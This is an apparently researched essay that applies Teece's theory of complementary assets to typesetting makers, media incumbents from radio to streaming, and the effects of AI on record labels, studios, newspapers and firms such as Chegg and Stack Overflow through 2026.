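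Teece calls the other things an invention needs, such as factories, distribution, servicing and a trusted name, *complementary assets*. A *generic* asset serves many purposes and is easy to buy or rent. Running shoes, for example, take little special equipment to make except the molds for the soles. A *specialized* asset suits a particular product and is hard for rivals to buy or copy quickly, like General Electric's reputation and service staff in hospitals.

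Suppose ten companies can each run an online music service for $3 a month per subscriber, and subscribers will pay $10 a month for one that has all the popular songs. If a single company owns those songs, the ten services will bid up the license until it costs nearly $7 a month per subscriber. The owner of the songs then gets most of the money, although it contributed nothing to the technology. If hundreds of companies own interchangeable songs, a license costs little, competition pushes the subscription price towards $3, and listeners benefit instead.

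Complementary assets protect established firms less in two cases. An inventor with a strong patent has time to build or rent the assets it needs, though Teece thinks such protection is the exception. The assets also matter less while firms are still competing over what the product should look like, because sales are small. Once one design wins, firms compete on price and volume, and the owners of specialized assets have the advantage.

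### Old fonts and new machines

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, tested the idea on the history, from 1886 to 1990, of typesetting machines, which arrange text into lines and columns for printing. Machines that cast type in hot metal gave way to photographic typesetting, then cathode-ray tubes, then lasers. Each change required skills that the established makers lacked. According to Study Smart's *Tripsas (1997)*, a set of student notes on the paper, newcomers displaced the established makers in only one of the three waves.

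*Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) cites Tripsas's finding that established typesetter makers invested at least as much as newcomers but produced inferior machines in every wave, so better machines don't explain their survival. Their factories were of little use for the next generation of machines, and their sales and service staff mattered less once customers began to buy typesetters for their own offices.

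Established typesetting machine makers had font libraries that kept their value as the technology changed. In *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, a 2021 Convergence interview, Tripsas says other firms found these large libraries hard to replicate, which gave the established makers time to learn each new technology. Some of the typefaces dated from the 1800s. A printer who needed a particular typeface presumably had a reason to wait for a slower machine that offered it.

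Font libraries could be copied, but only slowly. In *Fonts were not always universal*, the Lawlers recall that nearly every manufacturer stole typeface designs and sold them under similar names. Each machine needed fonts in its own format, so a rival that stole a design still had to produce it in the format its own machines used.

That barrier fell in the 1980s, when Adobe's PostScript language let designers create fonts that worked on any suitable printer. Typotheque's *New Faces* reports that by 1988 anyone with the right desktop software could make type. Mergenthaler Linotype, one of the old machine makers, could at least license its fonts to Adobe. The shops that set type for other businesses had no such income, and WhatTheyThink, a printing trade site, reports that only a few were left by 1995.

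### Four industries over 26 years

Tripsas studied only typesetting and knew how its history ended. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, compared four industries between 1972 and 1997. In each, a new technology had made the incumbents' technical skills obsolete. They judged that newcomers in computers and steel could reach customers through generic assets, because shops would sell a personal computer and independent dealers would sell steel from a small mill. Newcomers in pharmaceuticals and telecommunications needed specialized assets that the incumbents owned. A biotechnology company needed experience with clinical trials and a sales force that called on doctors, and a mobile-phone company needed the existing telephone network to connect its calls.

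They then looked for a change in the trend of the incumbents' return on equity and return on assets. They used a statistical test to determine the year of the change, and controlled for economic growth, seasonality and the number of competitors.

| Industry | New technology | Assets needed to sell it | Change in incumbents' profitability | Alliances per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | Turned down in 1983 | 5 |
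| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | Turned down in 1981 | 6 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialized | Turned up in 1985 or 1986 | 78 |
| Telecommunications | Mobile phones | Specialized | Turned up in 1985 or 1988 | 53 |

The number of alliances helps explain the difference. Genentech, a biotechnology start-up, created a genetically engineered insulin, and Eli Lilly took it through trials and sold it from 1982. By the late 1990s, established drug companies were selling seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs. They had developed none of the seven but kept about half of the revenue.

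All four industries moved in the predicted direction, but random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen. Rothaermel and Hill also classified the assets themselves, years after the outcomes were known. They acknowledge that the 1984 breakup of AT&T may have affected the telecommunications result, and that drug companies were also improving their traditional drugs. They measured the profits of incumbents as a group, so their results don't show how many firms stayed independent.

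There is some evidence that cash helped incumbents more where assets were generic, because newcomers had no reason to form alliances and incumbents had to buy the newcomers outright. Research spending mattered more where assets were specialized, because it helped incumbents choose and use a partner's technology.

### Catalogues and the law

Most media firms faced the reverse of the typesetters' problem. Cozzolino and Rothaermel point out in *Discontinuities, competition, and cooperation* that in music, television, film and newspapers, the internet replaced the incumbents' means of distribution but not their skill in making the work. Factories and delivery fleets lost value, but new distributors might now need the incumbents' works.

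A fair test of an asset is to ask what an analyst who relied on it would have forecast at the start of each episode. This test is relatively easy to run for a catalogue of older recordings or films. Of the 52 cases, 29 are record companies, studios or film and television groups that owned a large, legally protected catalogue when their period began.

| | Cases | Independent survivors | Absorbed | Displaced |
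|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large protected catalogue | 29 | 8 | 17 | 4 |
| No such catalogue | 23 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

The business stayed among the leaders in 86% of the cases with a catalogue and 57% of those without. But the owners kept their independence about equally often, in 28% of cases with a catalogue and 26% without. A catalogue earns money under any owner, so it may be as likely to attract acquirers as to keep a firm alive.

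The survival rate was 86% for catalogue owners and 57% for other firms. If the 52 cases were unrelated, a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in thirty. But they carry only about as much information as 19 unrelated firms, so the chance is nearer one in seven. The result also depends on whether the four record companies of 1922 count as catalogue owners. They owned old recordings that American copyright did not yet cover and that electrical recording soon made sound dated. Counting these firms as catalogue owners changes the rates to 79% and 63%.

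An analyst who judged the five major record companies by their catalogues in 1999 would have forecast that all of them would still be leaders in 2014. Four were, but EMI was not, even though it still owned the Beatles' recordings when Citigroup seized it. The analyst would also have missed the steep fall in the industry's revenue.

Court rulings were a poor guide to how incumbents would fare. Hollywood did not decline after the Supreme Court allowed home taping in 1984, and record sales did not recover after Napster lost in 2001. The law protected incumbents when an entrant needed a license and courts could reach it. Spotify and Netflix had to pay for the recordings and films they streamed, but with KaZaA, record companies were left to sue its users, who numbered in the millions.

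Copyright law also can't explain why Disney survived and MGM did not, since it applied to both. It can only help explain differences between countries or periods. In India, for example, the Gramophone Company lost much of its market to pirates and cheap re-recordings despite its huge catalogue.

### Owning or buying the new medium

NBC and CBS are the best examples of established firms protected by owning the new medium. Ranking the four radio networks in 1948 by their position in television would have predicted their fates well, since NBC and CBS stayed independent and Mutual, which had no television network, dropped out.

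In 2007, predicting survival from investment in streaming would have pointed to NBC Universal and News Corporation, which were launching Hulu, but neither survived as an independent company. Sony Pictures stayed independent without a large general streaming service.

According to Cozzolino and Rothaermel, incumbents tend to cooperate with one another instead of with newcomers when a technology attacks their distribution, as they did with Hulu. But Hulu's owners held back programs to protect their cable income. Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why this can be rational. A firm with valuable old assets may choose a less promising version of the new technology because that version keeps those assets useful, while a newcomer has no such assets to protect. Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, but its digital plans in the early 1990s centered on scanning customers' film negatives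 onto discs, which required people to keep buying film. Polaroid wanted a digital camera that also printed instant photographs. An old asset can therefore fund a firm's move into a new technology and also lead the firm to choose a less promising version of it.

Incumbents could also buy the newcomers. Rothaermel and Hill's reasoning implies that money should have been newspapers' most useful asset, because Craigslist and the job boards needed nothing that newspapers owned. Knight Ridder and Tribune bought the job site CareerBuilder in 2000, and Gannett took a third of it two years later. These were the three largest newspaper companies in 2005, but none was independent by the end of 2020. When Gannett split in 2015, its stakes in job and car sites went to the television company rather than the newspaper company.

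Established media firms have had mixed results from buying or funding new technology companies. Bertelsmann, the owner of BMG, lent Napster money in 2000, and Napster went bankrupt in 2002. News Corporation bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005 and sold it six years later for about $35 million. Disney did better when it bought control of the streaming technology company BAMTech in 2017 and built Disney+ on its system. A rich firm can afford such purchases, but it can also survive a few bad years, so it is hard to tell whether the purchases or the wealth itself keeps it in business.

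### Shops, presses and the local monopoly

Physical networks looked like strong protection because they were expensive and slow to build. Cozzolino and Verona (2022), in *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, studied six Italian newspapers from 1995 to 2019 and interviewed their managers. Before the internet, a publisher that owned its presses and managed delivery well could finish the paper later at night and include fresher news. Newspapers had built presses and advertising teams around their own formats and brands, so a rival could not easily buy the equivalent.

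Printing presses and delivery trucks were specialized assets by Teece's definition, but they lost most of their value because a website needed neither. Record chains and Blockbuster had the same problem with their shops. Most of Trans World's 1999 shops had closed by 2014, although an analyst in 1999 would have seen them as a barrier to newcomers. In contrast, the radio networks' contracts with local stations stayed useful in television.

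Local advertising monopolies protected newspapers from radio in the 1930s but not from the internet. In 2000, local newspapers still looked like some of the safest media businesses because of their high profit margins. Of the eight leading companies of 2005 that depended mainly on local or regional papers, only Advance and Hearst were still independent in 2020. Both were private and had large interests outside newspapers, so local monopolies probably don't explain their survival.

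Incumbents found it hard to rebuild what they had lost. In 2009 two national Italian papers set up a consortium to compete with Google by selling online advertising jointly. By 2013, 80 papers had joined, but Google already dominated the market.

### Brands that readers pay for

In 2005 the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* were among the very few American newspapers that large numbers of people across the country would pay for. A forecaster relying on this would have expected the New York Times Company and Dow Jones to last. Both businesses were still among the leaders in 2020, but News Corporation had owned Dow Jones since 2007. The *Times* brand also did little for the company online until the paper began charging online readers in 2011.

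Fame alone did not protect established firms. Shoppers knew Tower Records and Blockbuster as well as they knew any newspaper, but both chains sold other companies' works. In Cozzolino and Verona's sample, only the two national papers set up real paywalls, in 2016 and 2017, while the local and sports papers kept their websites free.

| Asset | Radio and television | Tape | File sharing | Streaming | Online ads and social platforms | Judgment |
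|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue and copyright | No copyright in recordings | Helped | Helped | Helped, most in music | Old news earned little | Predicts that the business survives, but not under the same owner |
| Enforceable law | Little help | Mixed | Little help | Helped | Little help | Matters when an entrant needs a license |
| Ownership of the new medium | Helped | Unclear | Absent | Mixed | Websites earned little | Helps if the medium soon makes money |
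| Money to buy entrants | – | – | No help | Mixed | No help | Accompanies survival |
| Shops or delivery | Station networks helped | – | No help | No help | No help | Fails when entrants have another route |
| Local advertising monopoly | Helped newspapers | – | – | – | Failed | Fails when advertisers have another route |
| Brand that readers pay for | – | – | – | – | Helped | Promising, but only two firms |

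A dash means the asset played no clear part in the episode. The table covers only past technologies, not AI's effect on these assets. Cozzolino and Verona note that AI would affect newspapers' core skill if it replaced human journalists.

### Forecasting without hindsight

Anyone who knows which firms survived can find an asset they owned and call it specialized. Teece's example of the IBM PC shows the problem. Writing a few years after the PC came out, he presented it as a triumph for a company that had contributed only a modest technical advance, and wrote that IBM might have "irreversibly eclipsed" Apple. In 2005, more than twenty years after the PC came out, Rothaermel and Hill listed IBM among the established computer firms that had lost ground to newcomers, and the theory fitted that account too.

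Newspapers' presses and computer makers' sales teams were costly, distinctive and slow to build, and both would have seemed specialized before the new technology arrived. Rothaermel and Hill accept that nobody can classify assets before a technology exists, but they think it is possible once the technology has appeared, before its effects are clear. In 1973, for example, someone could have seen that genetic engineering would change how companies discovered drugs but not how they tested and sold them.

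A forecaster can therefore ask whether the newcomer could run its business for several years without the incumbent's cooperation. Craigslist, Google, Facebook and KaZaA could. Spotify needed every major record company, while Netflix could replace any one studio. These answers match what happened fairly well, but the question was drawn from these same episodes. Testing it would require new cases, with the answers written down in advance.

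### Debt, management and timing

Debt explains several outcomes that assets do not. Suppose two record companies each earn $100 million a year before interest and pay 8% on their loans. One owes $200 million and the other $1.2 billion, so they pay $16 million and $96 million in interest. If a new technology cuts earnings by 30%, the first has $54 million left after interest, while the second is $26 million short. Lenders will soon control the second company and its catalogue, which may be as good as the first's.

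Debt contributed heavily to the decline of at least eight of the 52 firms: Columbia, MGM, EMI, Tower, Blockbuster, Tribune, MediaNews and McClatchy. None stayed independent, and five count as displaced. This list overstates the danger, because historians write more about the debts of companies that failed than about the debts of those that survived. The New York Times Company borrowed on very poor terms in 2009 and survived by selling other assets.

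Debt was also only partly visible in advance. Columbia, Tower and Blockbuster already owed a lot when their periods began, but EMI, Tribune and McClatchy took on their largest loans in deals of 2006 and 2007. Debt can also depend on a firm's assets. A catalogue with a steady income is good security for a loan, which probably helps explain why Citigroup lent so much for the purchase of EMI. The catalogue that protected EMI's business may therefore have made it easier to load the company with debt.

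Management is harder to test because observers tend to decide that managers were good after the company has done well. Cozzolino and Verona's sample includes two newspapers with the same publisher, which holds ownership roughly constant. The sports paper went online in 1997. The national paper did not open a dedicated online newsroom until 2000, partly because its strong journalists' union feared that the web would take print jobs. These differences in belief and labor relations clearly affected how quickly each paper moved online.

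It is less clear that speed affected results. The slow national paper introduced a paywall in 2016, a year before the national rival that had been online since 1997. The study also measures how far each paper changed its business model, not whether it made more money. Leemann et al. (2021) found that Axel Springer, the German newspaper publisher, learned about new opportunities while it was already building businesses around them. Like GEDI, though, it is a single successful company. Kodak and Polaroid both developed digital technology early, so Tripsas blames their failure on managers who couldn't imagine a different way to make money.

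For the owners, the timing of a sale mattered most. Knight Ridder counts as displaced, but its shareholders sold it to McClatchy before the recession for about 14 times what all of McClatchy sold for in 2020.

Investors can judge an asset correctly and still lose money. Warner Music's catalogue proved very valuable once paid streaming spread, but investors who bought the company's shares in 2005 had to sell at about half the price in 2011, four years before the industry's revenue began to grow again.

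## What AI has done to media firms so far

Only four years of the fifteen-year period that began with ChatGPT's release have passed, so it is too early to say which of today's leaders will keep their position. There is already some evidence on how well their assets hold up, and it differs a good deal between rights, audiences and the ability to make the work.

### The record companies and the song generators

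Suno and Udio are American start-ups whose software turns a written request into a finished song with vocals. Developers build such software by copying a very large number of recordings and training a model on them. In June 2024 the three majors sued both companies for copying without a license. Suno admitted in its reply that it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included some of the majors'.

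The majors then went separate ways. The table gives the position at the last reports, in the summer and fall of 2026.

| | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing, two cases | Settled October 2025, with a license |
| Sony | Suing, two cases | Suing, two cases |
| Warner | Settled November 2025, with a license | Settled November 2025, with a license |

Nobody has published what Suno or Udio paid. Universal's agreement with Udio combined compensation for the past with a license for a new subscription service, whose users cannot take the songs they make off the platform. Warner was less strict with Suno, whose paying users may still download songs. In return, Suno agreed to replace its old models with licensed ones, and each Warner artist can decide whether Suno may use their name and voice. Suno had begun training on licensed music by early September (Boisvert, *Suno Is Now (Legally)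 Training AI on Licensed Music*, 2026). Within days, Universal and Sony accused it of indirectly training its newest models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

How much Suno could owe depends mainly on how many recordings a court will consider. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringed, and the first suit lists 560 recordings, so the maximum is $84 million. In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 more, which they had found by running audio-recognition software over Suno's training data. The judge refused in August because the additions would delay a decision on Suno's main defense, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. He said the labels could sue separately, and PayAuthors' *Universal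 and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they did so on September 18, over 60,202 recordings.

The second suit is worth about $45 million at the legal minimum and about $9 billion at the maximum. Suno raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $5.4 billion, so it could easily pay the minimum, but the maximum would put it out of business. On October 30 Suno asked the court to pause the new case until the judge has ruled on the old one (PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026)). Sony's dispute with Udio has followed the same course. A New York judge limited that case to 333 recordings, and Sony responded with a second suit (Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

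The labels did win one argument in August. They can now claim that, to collect the recordings, Suno broke YouTube's protection against downloading, which carries a separate penalty of up to $2,500 per act. Suno could lose on that claim even if its training is found lawful.

Suno has now been in court for 30 months without a ruling on the main question. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* gives April 9, 2027 as the deadline for the motions that would settle it. Investors value Suno at about ten times what they did early in the case, whereas Napster closed 19 months after the record companies sued it.

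Little is known about why Universal and Sony are holding out. AI Law Wiki, a weak source, reports that talks stalled over fees and demands for shares in Suno. Such demands would fit the majors' past behavior, since they also took shares in Spotify. The American Federation of Musicians, a performers' union, has sued Warner and Universal over the money from the deals that did go through, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

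### What the courts have said about training

In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, the same doctrine that let households tape television in 1984. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Ohio State University Libraries compared the first three AI rulings and found that the first and last factors counted most. The first factor often depends on whether the use is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

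In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of books to train its chatbot Claude, whose answers did not resemble them. He also ruled that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a permanent library. Two days later another California judge ruled for Meta, but mainly because the writers suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. Contreras (2026), a law professor, summarizes that judge's view of training as "usually not fair use". The judge suggested that a flood of AI-made books could hurt the market for human ones even if no single book was a copy. That argument suits the record labels well, since Suno's songs compete for the same listeners as the recordings it learned from.

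The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rights holder. On September 29, 2026, the court in Philadelphia found that Ross Intelligence, a legal search company, had not made fair use of 2,243 summaries of points of law from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains that the court gave less weight to the presence of an AI model than to its purpose of competing with Westlaw. Ross had already shut its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

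Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a rights holders' group, makes the argument in its title. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance thinks the court erred on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a phrase when there are very few ways to express the idea. Unlike generative AI, Ross's software did not write anything but pointed users to court opinions, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes. The decision does not bind the courts in Massachusetts and New York that are hearing the music cases.

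European courts have decided less, and their rulings are mixed. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German songwriters' collecting society, over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. GEMA won again in July 2026, against Suno, in a ruling that *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls historic. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) cites first-hand accounts that the judges also considered American law and found the training unfair under it. Suno could still appeal. In London, the photo agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in November 2025. It had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain.

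Copyright holders are suing AI companies faster than judges can decide the cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 97 American suits on March 27, up from 80 seven weeks earlier, according to the UBC Wiki's record of the same tally. The plaintiffs include Disney, Warner Bros., the New York Times, Dow Jones and Advance's local papers.

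### How big the payments are

Anthropic has agreed to the largest payment so far. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it will pay about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. The $3,000 is four times the legal minimum of $750 a work and 2% of the maximum. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) adds that some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately.

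The settlement is a poor guide to future income because it compensates for piracy. Alsup also held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under that ruling, a developer owes a publisher only a one-time payment for one copy of a book, perhaps $20.

Newspapers and magazines have mostly sold licenses. The table compares the reported size of some deals with the sellers' revenue.

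| Payment | Size | Beside revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon to the New York Times Company | $20–25 million a year | Under 1% |
| OpenAI to News Corp | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | About 0.6% a year |
| OpenAI to People Inc., a magazine publisher | At least $16 million a year | About 1% |
| AI developers to Shutterstock, an image agency | $104 million in 2023 | 12% |
| Anthropic to authors and publishers | $1.5 billion, once | Under 5% of one year's revenue for all American publishers |

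Except at Shutterstock, these sums are small. They matter more to profit, because licensing existing articles costs almost nothing. Amazon now pays the New York Times Company a yearly fee equal to about 5% of the company's 2024 adjusted operating profit. But in 2024 the company spent $10.8 million, roughly half that fee, on its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Licensing music to AI companies could add only a little to recorded-music revenue at present. The AI music generator Suno said in February 2026 that it had annualized revenue of $300 million. If it paid 55% of that to the owners of recordings, as a streaming service might, they would receive $165 million a year, or about 0.5% of worldwide recorded-music revenue.

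### Search answers and readers

Newspapers could lose more from AI drawing away their readers than they have gained from licensing. In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States. Someone who searches for why a bridge is closed may now get the answer without visiting the site that reported it.

The Pew Research Center examined nearly 69,000 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of the visits where one appeared. Google objected that the sample of searches was unrepresentative. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the summaries, because Google tends to show them for questions, some of which never produced many clicks.

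Even taken at face value, the study implies a modest loss at that date, because only 18% of the searches produced a summary. The overall click rate would be 0.82 × 15% + 0.18 × 8%, or 13.7%, which is about 8% lower than the 15% rate without summaries. Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, found a similar decline in May and June 2025, when its median member received 10% fewer visits from Google search than a year earlier.

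Later figures are much worse. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute at Oxford University published data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for more than 2,500 news sites. Visits from Google search fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States in the year to November 2025. Some of that fall occurred because people were searching for news about the American presidential election in November 2024. At Pew's click rates, AI summaries alone would cut clicks by a third only if they appeared on about 70% of searches. AI answers are probably an important cause of the decline, but not the only one.

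Publishers that earn advertising revenue from search visits are the most exposed. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025 after its search visits fell by more than half in three years, although the decline began before the AI summaries appeared. Google's share of People Inc.'s traffic dropped from 54% to 24% in about two years, but the company still increased its digital revenue by 9% in the third quarter of 2025, partly by finding readers through other apps. Even a publisher with few subscribers can therefore sometimes adapt.

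Subscriptions reduce the harm from lost search traffic. The New York Times now depends on digital subscribers, who mostly open its apps or go straight to its site. Search made up about 37% of its web traffic in April 2025, down from 44% three years earlier, yet the company kept adding subscribers. This protection may weaken, though, because future subscribers often first come to a newspaper through search. Local papers have far fewer digital subscribers, so they are less protected.

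Publishers have difficulty keeping their work out of Google's AI summaries, because Google uses the same crawler for the summaries and its ordinary results. A publisher that blocks the crawler disappears from search. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over this in September 2025, and in January 2026 Britain's competition regulator proposed that Google should let publishers opt out of the summaries without leaving search.

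### Songs that few people hear

AI has quickly changed how music is made. Deezer, a French streaming service that scans its uploads for AI-made songs, found about 10,000 a day in January 2025, or 10% of everything it received. By April 2026 it was finding almost 75,000 a day, or 44%.

AI-made songs still make up a small share of listening. Deezer put them at between 1% and 3% of plays in April 2026 and judged 85% of those plays to be fraudulent, generated by bots to collect royalties. Genuine plays of AI-made songs were therefore between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. In the earlier example of a service that sets aside $55 million a month for recordings, AI-made songs would earn at most about $250,000 a month if the service caught every bot, and up to $1.65 million if it caught none.

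These figures come from one fairly small company that also sells its detection software. They cover only songs made wholly by AI, not those in which a producer used AI for the drums or a backing vocal. The share of listening is also rising, from about 0.5% in 2025.

Few people listen to AI-made songs because, like any new act, they struggle to get anyone to press play. Poor quality doesn't explain it, since 97% of the 9,000 people in a 2025 survey commissioned by Deezer could not tell AI-made songs from human ones. A country song by Breaking Rust, an AI-made act, topped a Billboard chart of download sales in November 2025, but that took only about 3,000 sales. Music services are also pushing back. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed 75 million spam tracks in a year, and Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI music in January 2026, according to Woodbridge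 and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*.

### The studios and AI video

Film companies have used AI mostly to save money on effects. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said in July 2025 that the team behind the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used AI to show a building collapsing and finished the shot ten times faster than it could have with ordinary tools. His claim covers only one shot, and he has an interest in presenting it as a success. No big studio has yet released a successful feature film made mainly with AI, so the studios' control of expensive production remains largely untested.

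On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, and an app for sharing them. Users immediately made clips of famous characters, and the Hollywood studios' trade association complained. Disney and Universal had already sued the image generator Midjourney that June, and Warner Bros. sued it in September.

Disney then tried licensing. In December 2025 it agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters for three years, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped the investment before putting in any money. Disney kept its characters and lost little. Record companies run the same risk with their licenses, because a new AI service may close before it pays them.

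Lionsgate, a smaller studio, instead agreed in September 2024 to let Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, train a private model on the studio's film library. A year later TheWrap, a trade publication, reported that the project had struggled because the library was too small. If that is right, a catalogue that viewers value can still be of little use for training, because a video model needs more footage than any single studio owns.

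### Chegg, Stack Overflow and the picture agencies

Chegg, an American company, sells students answers to homework questions by subscription. Its revenue roughly halved in three years, from $767 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, to $618 million in 2024 and about $377 million in 2025. It cut 22% of its staff in May 2025 and another 45% that October. Its growth had already stopped in 2022, when students returned to classrooms after the pandemic, but that doesn't fully explain such a large drop. The obvious further explanation is that chatbots answer the same questions for free. Chegg also blames Google's AI summaries and has sued Google over them.

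Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has lost activity even faster. Users posted roughly 100,000 questions a month before ChatGPT and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. Questions had been declining for years, so a before-and-after comparison overstates ChatGPT's effect. To account for this, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared the site in a 2024 study with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the chatbot was then of little help. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release.

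The company that owns the site has done better than the site. Its revenue reached about $115 million in the year to March 2025, and its losses shrank. It sells a private version of its software to employers, and it has sold Google and OpenAI convenient access to its answers. It cannot charge for exclusive rights to its users' posts, because their license lets anyone reuse them.

Revenue at the picture agency Shutterstock rose from $828 million in 2022 to $935 million in 2024, and at its rival Getty from $926 million to $939 million. Picture agencies had seemed likely to suffer first from AI, since image generators can produce passable stock photographs in seconds. Shutterstock grew partly by selling images to train AI models and by buying other businesses. Getty also sells news and sports photographs, which have to show real events, so a model can't generate them. The two companies agreed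 in January 2025 to merge, which suggests that neither was confident of prospering alone.

Copyright protected both Chegg's answers and Shutterstock's pictures, yet the two firms' results were very different. Copyright stops copying, but ChatGPT and image generators can replace a particular answer or picture without copying it. A student who wants to know how to solve an equation doesn't care who wrote the explanation, while a newspaper that needs a picture of last night's goal cares whether the picture is real.

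### Computing power, data and distribution

A version of Teece's question also applies to the owners of AI models, since a model earns money only together with other assets. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply his argument to the companies that build large general-purpose models in *Old Moats for New Models*. They ask first whether a developer can keep its methods to itself, and then whether rivals can obtain the other assets they need.

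On the first point, they think patents matter little. Google researchers published the design behind modern chatbots in 2017. Developers instead protect themselves by keeping secret the fine details of training and the *weights*, the numbers a model learns. But weights can leak, as they did in March 2023, when somebody posted those of Llama, a model from Facebook's owner, Meta. By the end of that year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and universities were derived from Llama.

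Those who copied Meta's model did not gain the company's other advantages. Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets: computing power for training, the capacity to run the model for millions of users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and user feedback. Most are expensive, and several grow with use. Meta's plan to own 350,000 of the leading AI chips by the end of 2024 would have cost roughly $10 billion at retail prices. A company that already owns a web browser or a messaging app can also offer its own model to that product's users. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a few large firms to control the underlying models, while newcomers build applications on top of them, much as independent developers sell through Apple's app store.

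Azoulay and colleagues give several arguments against this. Cheaper training methods could make computing power less scarce. A large firm might give its models away to weaken its rivals, as Meta was then doing. The industry could also be concentrated among newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both young companies, which supports this last possibility, but Microsoft financed OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet financed Anthropic, so both are only partly independent of the incumbents.

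If courts require licenses for training, media firms will own something that every developer needs, but only the richest developers will be able to pay for it. Smaller developers would drop out, a problem that Azoulay and colleagues raise. Record companies and other rights holders would then face fewer bidders, and a license with two possible buyers may sell for much less than one with ten.

Who holds the scarce asset today depends on the industry. In news it is mostly Google, because thousands of publishers report the same events and Google controls the page where readers look for them. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which one company owned all the popular songs. The *Times* is a partial exception because its readers look for the *Times* specifically.

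Record companies still hold the familiar songs that Spotify cannot run without, but their position is weaker when it comes to making new songs. Suno operated for two years without a license from any major label and attracted hundreds of millions of dollars. Its deal with Warner gives Suno things it could not easily take, such as artists' voices and relief from one of the lawsuits. Studios are in a similar position because they hold famous characters but other companies own the video models. Unlike music listeners, however, viewers have already accepted substitutes from Netflix.

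### What firms and investors expect

Most of the large figures for AI's effect on media firms are forecasts. In a Reuters Institute survey published in January 2026, publishers said they expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% over the next three years. A 2024 study for CISAC, the international federation of songwriters' and other creators' societies, predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC campaigns for licensing, so it has an interest in a high figure. Recorded music revenue has kept growing so far, though that is the labels' income, not the songwriters'.

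Suno's $5.4 billion valuation also depends on a forecast. It is about 18 times the revenue rate the company reported in February, which makes sense only if investors expect Suno to grow quickly and avoid damages close to the maximum. The recent fall in Universal's share price may reflect worry that AI music will hurt its business, but investors had other reasons to sell, including doubts about how much longer streaming can grow.

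Investors have sometimes correctly anticipated a firm's decline. In May 2023 Chegg's chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing the arrival of new customers, and the shares lost nearly half their value in a day. Quarterly revenue was then down only 7% from a year earlier, but annual revenue later halved.

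## Whether the past episodes are a valid guide to AI

The 52 cases from radio to social platforms help a forecaster only if a media firm facing AI resembles the firms in them. Choosing a comparison group is difficult because every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Even if both figures are correct, a doctor can't tell from them whether to send an English patient with tuberculosis there. Counting only English patients with tuberculosis would help if there were enough of them, but this man also has an age, a job and a family history, and a group that matched him in every respect would contain only him.

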